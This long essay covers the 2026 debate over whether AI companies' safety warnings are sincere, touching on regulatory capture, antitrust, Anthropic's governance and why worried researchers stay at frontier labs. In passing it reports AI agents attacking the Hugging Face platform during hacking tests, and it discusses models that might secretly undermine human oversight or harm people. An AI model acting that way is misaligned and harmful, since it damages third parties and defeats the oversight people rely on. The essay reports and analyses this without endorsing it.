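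Others think the warnings are a distraction. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says the companies have again turned the conversation to existential risk and away from present dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Her comments appear in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that also lists surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres as neglected subjects. If she is right, companies will probably avoid discussing present harms, and other people will probably pay less attention to those harms.

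The evidence for distraction is weak so far. Amodei based much of his argument on a hacking incident that had already happened, and he admitted that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain different news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. But politicians have limited time for legislation, so Shoker could still be right about Congress even if she is wrong about the public.

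The most common accusation is regulatory capture. Sacks makes it, and he and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. People who disagree about most other things share this worry. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making the industry more concentrated and less transparent. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

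Backers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, fear more specifically that an attempt to control AI could end in restrictions on Chinese models. Most of the best open models come from China, which probably wouldn't join a voluntary slowdown. Open models are usually cheaper than those of Anthropic or OpenAI, so American businesses would lose a cheap alternative. Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have both embraced open models. Some of these critics have interests of their own. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that companies need to compete in AI.

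Whether a slowdown would preserve the leaders' position depends on which companies it restricts. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some scale and a challenger's scores 80. If a rule holds every company to 5 points of improvement a year, the gap stays at 20 points. If the rule restricts only the leader and the challenger improves by 15 points a year, both score 110 after two years. A ban on the challenger's model would help the leader most.

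Amodei's proposed limits cover frontier companies in democratic countries, so on their own they would let everyone else catch up. But he writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

### Alexander's case against a plot

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, published the best-known defence of the companies' sincerity, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on 15 October. Alexander (2026) calls the stories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false" and offers three kinds of evidence.

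Alexander begins with experts who have no company to promote. In the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics according to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander notes that he is the one of the three who runs a $3 billion AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

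This evidence is strong, though Alexander overstates parts of it. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google until he resigned to speak out. Many safety organisations also have close ties to the frontier companies. Neither point accounts for the results of a survey of people who publish at the main AI conferences. In Field's smaller survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the danger exaggerated, which is the opposite of what a sales campaign would produce.

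Alexander then shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies. A 62-page transcript from October 2013 records Amodei debating strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei didn't yet work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about an arms race and hoped that AI developers could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies might eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

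The Hedley story is probably Alexander's best evidence, because it covers Amodei's remedy as well as his fear. That remedy, agreement among companies followed by international coordination, is roughly what he proposed in 2026, so he can't have thought of it to help sell Anthropic's shares. Altman and Musk also warned about AI before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced the company, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk had suggested the year before that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

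People can use beliefs they have long held for new purposes. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, and his company was ahead. The incidents of that summer explain the change at least as well as the company's position does, but we can't tell from the 2013 transcript which mattered more.

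Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". There is good evidence for this in the case of hype, because Anthropic could have advertised powerful AI by talking about cures without mentioning extinction. Earlier in 2026, a director suggested that the company improve its image with a campaign about AI's promise in fields such as drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot, saying the stakes for humanity were too high for that approach, according to The Information. Investors have complained that he ignores advice, and one said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

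Yet Anthropic ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of tombstones, and urged people to ask hard questions about AI. So the company uses its seriousness about danger as part of its brand. It still raised $81 billion in November despite its warnings. Investors may have ignored them, or may have taken them as a sign of how valuable the technology would become.

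The argument from stupidity is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture. The September call brought the companies a fall in share prices, a lawsuit and hostility from the White House, but they may not have expected all of this when they made it. These results also don't rule out an attempt to shape the rules, since lobbying often fails.

### Sincere, and good for business

Gavin Baker, a prominent technology investor, took a position that Alexander's evidence doesn't address. Baker said Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker's own objection, which doesn't depend on anyone lying, was that he didn't want a few humans to control intelligence.

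Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, is a similar case. He warned that rules backed by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, while saying he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning deserves some weight because, as a shareholder, he would presumably profit from the oligopoly.

Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for laws that attract both moral and commercial support. Bruce Yandle introduced it in 1983 with the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal drink when the shops were shut. In AI, the same chief executive can sincerely support a safety law on principle and also profit from it.

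Sincere concern about AI's risks may even make someone keener to protect a lead. In his November essay, Amodei argues that these risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. If he is right, it matters a great deal that careful people are in front. Alexander makes this reasoning explicit in *Against SURA* (2026). If the world fails to agree on a pause, his fallback is for companies that take alignment seriously to get as far ahead as possible, then stop near the brink of superintelligence and use their lead to do safety research. Anyone who accepts this plan has an unselfish reason to want those companies far ahead, which is the outcome Gurley fears.

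The most useful evidence is therefore the detail of what the companies ask for. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. This criticism is partly unfair, because Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators in the same essay that made the proposals, and a company that takes on a burden first can reasonably ask others to share it. OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require frontier companies, including OpenAI, to admit outside evaluators.

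A draft bill leaked from Anthropic supports Karpf better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was clearly better than passing nothing. He wants stronger rules, so he can't easily be dismissed as an opponent of AI safety. Replacing existing laws with a text that the regulated company wrote is what the theory of capture predicts, though there are also innocent reasons to prefer one national rulebook to fifty state ones.

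### Who controls Anthropic

Karpf's simplest argument is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". When the essay appeared, many people expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and it filed publicly on 26 October. The timing is awkward, but a founder who believes that careful companies must stay ahead would also want money for computing power. Going ahead with the share sale shows that Amodei put competing above stopping, a priority he had never denied.

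The filing also showed that public shareholders have almost no say in the company, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The co-founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

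Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens the idea that they are motivated by money, though a founder with $10 billion in shares would still keep $2 billion. But they can give the shares away without losing the special vote, so the pledge does not address concerns like Baker's about power.

A structure like this is little evidence of motive, because a founder who wanted the freedom to sacrifice profit for safety would choose it, and so would one who simply disliked being overruled. But it means Anthropic's leaders can't plausibly claim that public shareholders forced them to race, though they could still blame their rivals and the need to keep raising money. If the founders changed their minds about safety, outside shareholders could do very little about it. The main check would be the Trust, whose powers have no end date but can be amended.

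### An illegal agreement to slow down?

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors.

The theory has some basis in antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to sell less or charge more because customers then get less for their money. If four companies agree to improve their chatbots more slowly, subscribers pay the same monthly fee for a worse product than competition would have given them. A good motive isn't generally a defence. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

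The hard part for the subscribers is showing that the companies had an agreement. Since 2007, the US Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to point to more than similar behaviour, and four executives praising the same essay does not meet that requirement by itself. OpenAI representatives have since told reporters that the company talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, which may help the plaintiffs. But competitors can discuss a pause without agreeing to one, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after the essay.

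Whatever happens in court, the suit makes a joint slowdown riskier for companies. It also gives a cynical company a respectable reason to do nothing. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would protect honest safety talks and make it harder to use legal risk as an excuse.

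### Distrusted either way

On 14 September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). The same day, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. That week, Legum (2026) called Amodei's solutions "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. A stronger proposal might have satisfied Olson and Legum but would have looked even more like a cartel to Sacks.

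In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains why proof that the companies' warnings are sincere can make distrust worse. When people hear that AI could soon destroy the world, and that its builders believe this, he says, they naturally wonder whether they are dealing with a death cult. He finds Scott Alexander's fallback plan much more thoughtful in tone than openly domineering arguments for American supremacy in AI, but he thinks they amount to the same thing in practice, because in both the good side speeds up to stay ahead of the bad side.

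A company in this position can't prove its sincerity through public statements, because they are such weak evidence. Suppose a critic thinks honesty and scheming equally likely, and that a market leader of either kind would call for a slowdown 60% of the time. The critic then learns nothing about the leader's honesty from the call. If an honest leader would accept heavy liability for its own products 40% of the time and a scheming one 5%, a leader's acceptance should move the critic to odds of 8 to 1 in favour of honesty. By this standard, Anthropic's six-week delay in November was better evidence than the September essay, because the company gave something up. The delay did little for the company's proposals to Congress, though, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

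Critics who already accept that Amodei is sincere, such as Baker and Karpf, need rules that don't depend on his good character. Liability is one option with unusually broad support. Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that AI companies are responsible for harm their products cause. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so a company can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Liability would give every developer a reason to be cautious without anyone setting a common pace. It works much less well for the disasters Amodei describes, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and compensation comes after the damage.

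Inspection also has broad support. Sacks called audit standards a "good idea", provided the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. He and Amodei agree that outsiders should examine frontier companies, but Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested. According to Bradley Olson, several well-connected people in Washington are now thinking of setting up their own evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as requiring companies to fix the faults testers find.

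## Why do researchers who doubt success stay at these companies?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger, but stayed in his job. People in Hubinger's position usually argue that others will build the technology anyway, so careful people should lead its development. This argument can justify work that will probably fail, but only if the work does very little harm, and people who worry about AI disagree sharply about whether that is true.

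### What Coxon alleged

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, working to make models more capable. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. Within months he decided that no company was fit to build AI that outperforms people at a broad range of tasks.

His main criticism was that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He gave a different explanation for each. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think they have to reach superintelligence first because no one else will act responsibly. So he accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but objected to their bet.

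He called this bet "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). He wanted American companies to agree on a slower pace, and thought this had become more realistic since the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He added that stopping a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

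*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

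Coxon also revealed no secrets and named no particular misconduct, which annoyed some journalists. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of stirring up fear without proof of any negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company. Forlini partly agreed, but thought a resignation without documents might make it easier for other researchers to speak up.

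The critics are right that Coxon's post lacks detail, but his argument doesn't need it. If the danger comes from a race that everyone can see, there may be no incriminating email. The resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but without more detail it is weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions, especially since he had worked there for only four months.

Acting on his view meant giving up his Anthropic shares. Employees have to stay six months before their shares become theirs, and he left after four, shortly before the company was due to go public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but a slowdown would probably make them less valuable, so they give him no obvious reason to ask for one.

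Anonymous insiders may have good reason to fear for their jobs, but their complaints are harder to weigh because readers can't tell how senior they are or what they stand to gain or lose. Coxon put his name to his claims, so readers can take his position and interests into account.

### What Hubinger agreed with

Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the reply had about 41 million views within two days.

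Hubinger was confirming only Coxon's sentence about what the people building AI believe, though many readers took this as an endorsement of the whole post. He did not agree that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and "trying its best" suggests he thinks otherwise. Coxon also gave a shorter timeframe, writing that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covers ten years.

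Hubinger later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. In its Risk Report that August, Anthropic had also judged the risk of a catastrophe from its current models to be low, partly because the models probably weren't capable enough to undermine human oversight in secret. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so someone can accept the report's conclusion and still be as frightened as Hubinger.

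Hubinger already had doubts in 2022. Newton quotes a talk from that year in which Hubinger guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill us would simply do so. Ignorance of the problem therefore can't explain why he stayed.

A second Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI, wrote in a personal capacity that Coxon's thread was "very worth reading". He wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. The plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align current systems. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He gave no figures, though someone in his job is well placed to notice.

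The replies shocked some people more than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport writes that Anthropic's engineers say they are building what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction and have declared "no interest in stopping". The second claim is wrong. Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down", and he had signed the employees' letter asking the US government to help them do it. But Newport's concern has a real basis, because most people who thought their employer's product had a one in ten chance of killing everyone would be expected to give a very good reason for staying.

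### The case for being at the front

Marks says developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Anthropic relied on the second reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

An individual researcher can make the argument while assuming much less than the company must. Anthropic's version assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race, but a safety researcher can wish nobody had founded the company and still want it to have a good safety team, because it will train its next model whether or not that researcher stays. Marks says he works there because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction, and he could have that reason with almost any opinion of the company.

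This reasoning fits Hubinger's job much better than Coxon's. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company becomes less able to find and fix dangerous faults. Losing a pretraining researcher instead makes it less able to build more powerful models, and someone who fears those models may well count that as a gain. So both men could have made the right choice. The two kinds of job overlap, though, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product.

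The effect of staying or leaving also depends on who would replace the researcher. If their replacements would be nearly as good, Hubinger does little good by staying and Coxon achieves little by leaving. The most capable and most worried safety researchers are probably the hardest to replace, since a company can easily hire someone competent who thinks concerns about AI safety are overblown.

Access is another reason to stay. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but they usually can't see it during training or change how the company trains it. An insider may be able to do both if managers listen.

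People inside can also speak with more authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning as Coxon at least four times since 2023 but reached far fewer people. The Hugging Face attack and growing anger about data centres and jobs had prepared the public for Coxon's warning. But Forlini thinks the quick agreement from inside Anthropic also made people see how serious the matter was. It is easier to dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled than the person still in charge of the work.

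Insiders have to be careful about what they say. When Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he published a long account of his reasons and of his views on safety-minded people working at frontier companies. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the text to both organisations' communications staff first. That is ordinary courtesy, and there is no sign that anyone changed his argument. Still, outsiders can't see the limits on what even a frank insider will say.

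A less flattering explanation is that these jobs are interesting, prestigious and extremely well paid, so people find arguments for keeping them. That is surely true of some, but it doesn't settle whether their arguments are good. Critics outside the companies have similar but weaker incentives, since a research post at a nonprofit is also pleasant and its funders may like to hear that companies can't be reformed. By forfeiting his shares, Coxon showed that he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong.

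### What a 4.5% chance is worth

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how a researcher could expect to fail and still think the work worthwhile. Suppose a company's alignment team has a 0.3 chance of finding a method that works on very capable AI in time. If it finds one, there is a 0.5 chance that the company adopts it, since the method may be slow or expensive. If the company adopts it, there is a 0.3 chance that its rivals do the same or that somebody restrains them. The chance of getting through all three stages is

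$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.045.$$

Now suppose that a good outcome is 60% likely even if nobody makes the attempt. The attempt can then make a difference only in the other 40% of cases, so it adds

$$0.045 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The chance of a good outcome goes from 60% to 61.8%. (This assumes that getting through all three stages guarantees a good outcome, which is generous.)

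An effort that fails more than 95% of the time can still be very valuable. If a bad outcome means that everyone dies, reducing its probability by 1.8 percentage points is equivalent to saving 144 million people out of 8 billion. If a thousand researchers contributed equally, each could take credit for 144,000 of them. Few other careers offer the chance to do that much good, which helps explain why someone might stay in a job where they expect to fail.

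By the same calculation, the attempt is worth making only if its side effects lower the chance of a good outcome by less than 1.8 percentage points. Suppose the presence of respected safety researchers reassures politicians and makes a strong law 5 points less likely. If that law would have raised the chance of a good outcome by 20 points, the reassurance lowers it by 1 point. Suppose the team's work also makes the company's products more useful, which speeds up the race and lowers the chance by another point. The attempt then does slightly more harm than good. Each of the thousand researchers would be responsible for an expected net loss of 16,000 lives while believing they had saved 144,000, and nobody involved would be likely to notice.

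Doubling any one of the three chances doubles the benefit, to 3.6 points. A law that made rivals twice as likely to adopt a method would help as much as research that made the method twice as likely to exist. But the company's own chance of adopting it can't rise above 1, so the benefit would reach only 3.6 points even if the company were completely sincere and its safety team had full control. Raising either of the other two chances to 1 would bring the benefit to 6 points. On these numbers, reforming the company matters less than solving the technical problem or dealing with its rivals.

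Multiplying these numbers is only safe if each one already accounts for the earlier stages. People tend to estimate them separately, and then any links between the stages can change the answer a lot.

| How the chances are linked | Chance of getting through all three stages | Gain in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 4.5% | 1.8 points |
| Half the possible methods are cheap, and the company adopts those with a chance of 0.9 and rivals with 0.54. The rest are costly, and the chances are 0.1 and 0.06 | 7.4% | 3.0 points |
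| Adopting the method slows the company down and tempts rivals to overtake it, so their chance falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.6 points |
| The team succeeds mainly where alignment is easy, and 85% of those cases would have gone well without it | 4.5% | 0.7 points |

The average chances in the second row are still 0.5 and 0.3, but the gain is larger because a cheap method tends to get through both stages. This is a reason for researchers to look for cheap methods, even if they are somewhat lower in quality. People inside the companies are most likely to overlook the last row. If a problem is easy enough for one team to solve, another team might well have solved it too, so the first team's success changes less than it seems to.

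These calculations can't settle whether Hubinger or anyone else should stay, because nobody knows the inputs. Replacing the first 0.3 with 0.03, for example, gives a benefit of 0.18 points, which even a small harmful side effect would cancel. But the calculations do help locate the disagreement. They show that a high chance of failure is a poor objection to working at a frontier company, and that making things slightly worse in other ways is a very serious one.

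### Are the safety teams only a pretence?

Some people who worry about AI say that company safety teams exist mainly for show. On this view, leaders don't seriously intend to solve alignment, so they won't give a team the computing power, staff or data it needs, and they will get in its way whenever its findings threaten profits or embarrass the company. If they are right, the chance of adoption in the arithmetic above would be close to zero instead of 0.5, and the researchers would do little except lend the company their reputations.

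The treatment of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which led to Jan Leike's resignation, is the best evidence for this view. Yet Coxon, who had worked at both companies and had just denounced them, did not share it. Hubinger's post is also hard to reconcile with it, because if the business depended on researchers pretending that the threat wasn't serious, the post would have been a disaster for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

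People who think the companies' concern about safety is a pretence can fairly answer that a company can let people talk about extinction without letting them delay a product. Leaders' public statements are weak evidence for the same reason. Alexander shows that the leaders feared AI long before they had companies, but a person can fear AI and still refuse a safety team's request for more chips. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delayed training run are better evidence of concern, because in both cases the company gave up time. They make a chance of zero look much too low, though they don't show whether a company would adopt a method that delayed it by years.

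A technical disagreement underlies the argument about motives. Some researchers expect successful alignment to look like ordinary machine learning, in which people train large models, watch how they behave and adjust the training. They think company teams are doing the right work. Others think these methods cause the problem and that applying more of them won't fix it. To them, the same work looks like an elaborate way of avoiding the problem, so they are quicker to suspect bad faith.

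Distrust of leaders can also lead to a milder conclusion. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), concedes that Anthropic's plan "isn't inherently doomed". But the writer says the plan depends on trusting the people in charge, and feels barely more able to judge their character than that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a celebrated donor to the movement until his enormous fraud was exposed. Without that trust, the writer sees Anthropic as just "another player to an AI arms race".

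Many effective altruists misjudged FTX, so it is reasonable for them to doubt their own judgement of character. The writer also says that the safety community played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and is quite uncertain but thinks the world might be better without any of them. People who defend working inside these companies can accept all of this. Regret about how the three companies started is a much better argument against founding a fourth, because it doesn't settle whether the existing companies' safety teams should be strong or weak.

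### Would the effort do more good outside?

Others accept that the teams are sincere but think worried people should work for regulation or a halt to AI development. Coxon, for example, resigned and appealed to other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of just carrying on with their work. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and require the US government to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

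This position is strong because it deals with the rivals directly. A safety team can do little about the third chance in the arithmetic, and raising it helps whichever company finds a method first. A halt would also give researchers more time to find a method. Coxon argued that attempting to align AI at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and hardly anyone at the companies claims to be that confident.

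People who stay can answer that a halt isn't currently an option. In early September, the Trump administration was resisting limits on AI and had just persuaded the other G20 members to back guidelines for lighter regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The Rundown AI lists questions that a temporary ban leaves open, such as who would agree to it, what it would cover and how anyone would enforce it. Coxon himself admitted he didn't feel the world was on track to prevent a global race. But a small chance of a halt is not by itself a reason to give up on one, since people who defend working inside the companies are relying on small chances too.

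Newport has a cheaper proposal, which is for Anthropic and OpenAI to stop developing one narrow kind of agent. He believes they could do so "with essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". He doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, and thinks the danger comes from agents that companies equip with hacking tools, release from the usual safeguards and leave running unsupervised for days. Ordinary coding agents, by contrast, have long lists of commands they will never carry out. He also approves of the AI critic Gary Marcus's call to boycott both companies' consumer products.

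Newport is probably too optimistic about the cost. If he were right, the usual argument for staying in the race would be much weaker, because a company can't blame competition for a risk that earns it nothing. But companies now advertise their agents' ability to work for a long time without supervision as one of their main features. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the summer's incidents happened while the companies were testing how good their models were at hacking. A company that gave up such tests would know less about what its models can do. Running them with far better containment would address much of Newport's complaint and seems hard to object to.

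Researchers could also leave for a nonprofit, and that choice depends heavily on which group is more likely to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies have a 20% chance of solving alignment and nonprofits would have an 80% chance if they had enough time. Raising the companies' chance by 1 point then adds only 0.2 points to the overall chance, because it helps only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail. If the same work speeds up AI and lowers the nonprofits' chance by a quarter of a point, the benefit is gone. But if the nonprofits' chance is only 5%, the extra point at the companies adds 0.95 points, and the nonprofits' chance would have to fall by about 1.2 points to cancel it.

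Most people who fear AI would find an 80% chance of success for nonprofits far too high, since nonprofits have little computing power and no one has solved the problem. A blanket rule against working on alignment at frontier companies therefore depends on a premise that few of the people it is meant for accept. A narrower rule against work that mostly makes models more capable or easier to sell is justified under almost any estimate of the chances of success.

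Efforts inside and outside the companies help each other more than the quarrel between them suggests. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Sanders defended his plan for a pause by pointing out that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. He could say so because people like Hubinger and Marks had stayed and spoken about it. If politicians do impose a pause, someone will have to use the time to work on alignment, or the danger will be the same when it ends. The two efforts compete mainly for people, because an experienced researcher who spends the year on experiments can't also spend it advising Congress.

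### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts that are hard to get. People disagree about how often managers accept a safety team's advice when it is expensive, how much alignment research speeds up other AI work, and whether public alarm makes an international agreement likely or just possible. Evidence could change these opinions. The theory of pretence would be much less convincing if a frontier company held back a profitable model for a year because its safety team asked it to. If several of the company's most worried researchers resigned with records of refused requests, the case for staying would be much weaker.

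Even if everyone used the same numbers, they would still disagree about other things, including whether to take part in something dangerous in order to make it less so. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a version of this problem in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought that judging only by results overlooks the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, in addition to their responsibility for what happens.

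A researcher who agrees with Williams might leave Anthropic while believing that leaving will make the world slightly less safe. A researcher who cares only about results would call that self-indulgent. Safety researchers can reply that their case is better than George's because they work on the protective equipment, not the weapon. The strength of this reply depends on whether their work really is separate from the product, which is a question of fact.

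Coxon's remark about a private company's Slack raises a different moral question, about who is entitled to take the risk. Suppose Anthropic's leaders could show that racing gave humanity a 90% chance of a wonderful future and a 10% chance of extinction, and that every alternative was worse. Someone who judges actions by their results would tell them to go ahead, but someone who thinks people have a right to a say in whether others gamble with their lives would still object, because almost none of the eight billion people affected agreed to it. More alignment research can't answer that objection, but a vote in a legislature would partly answer it, which may be why even some researchers who have decided to stay signed a letter asking their government to step in.
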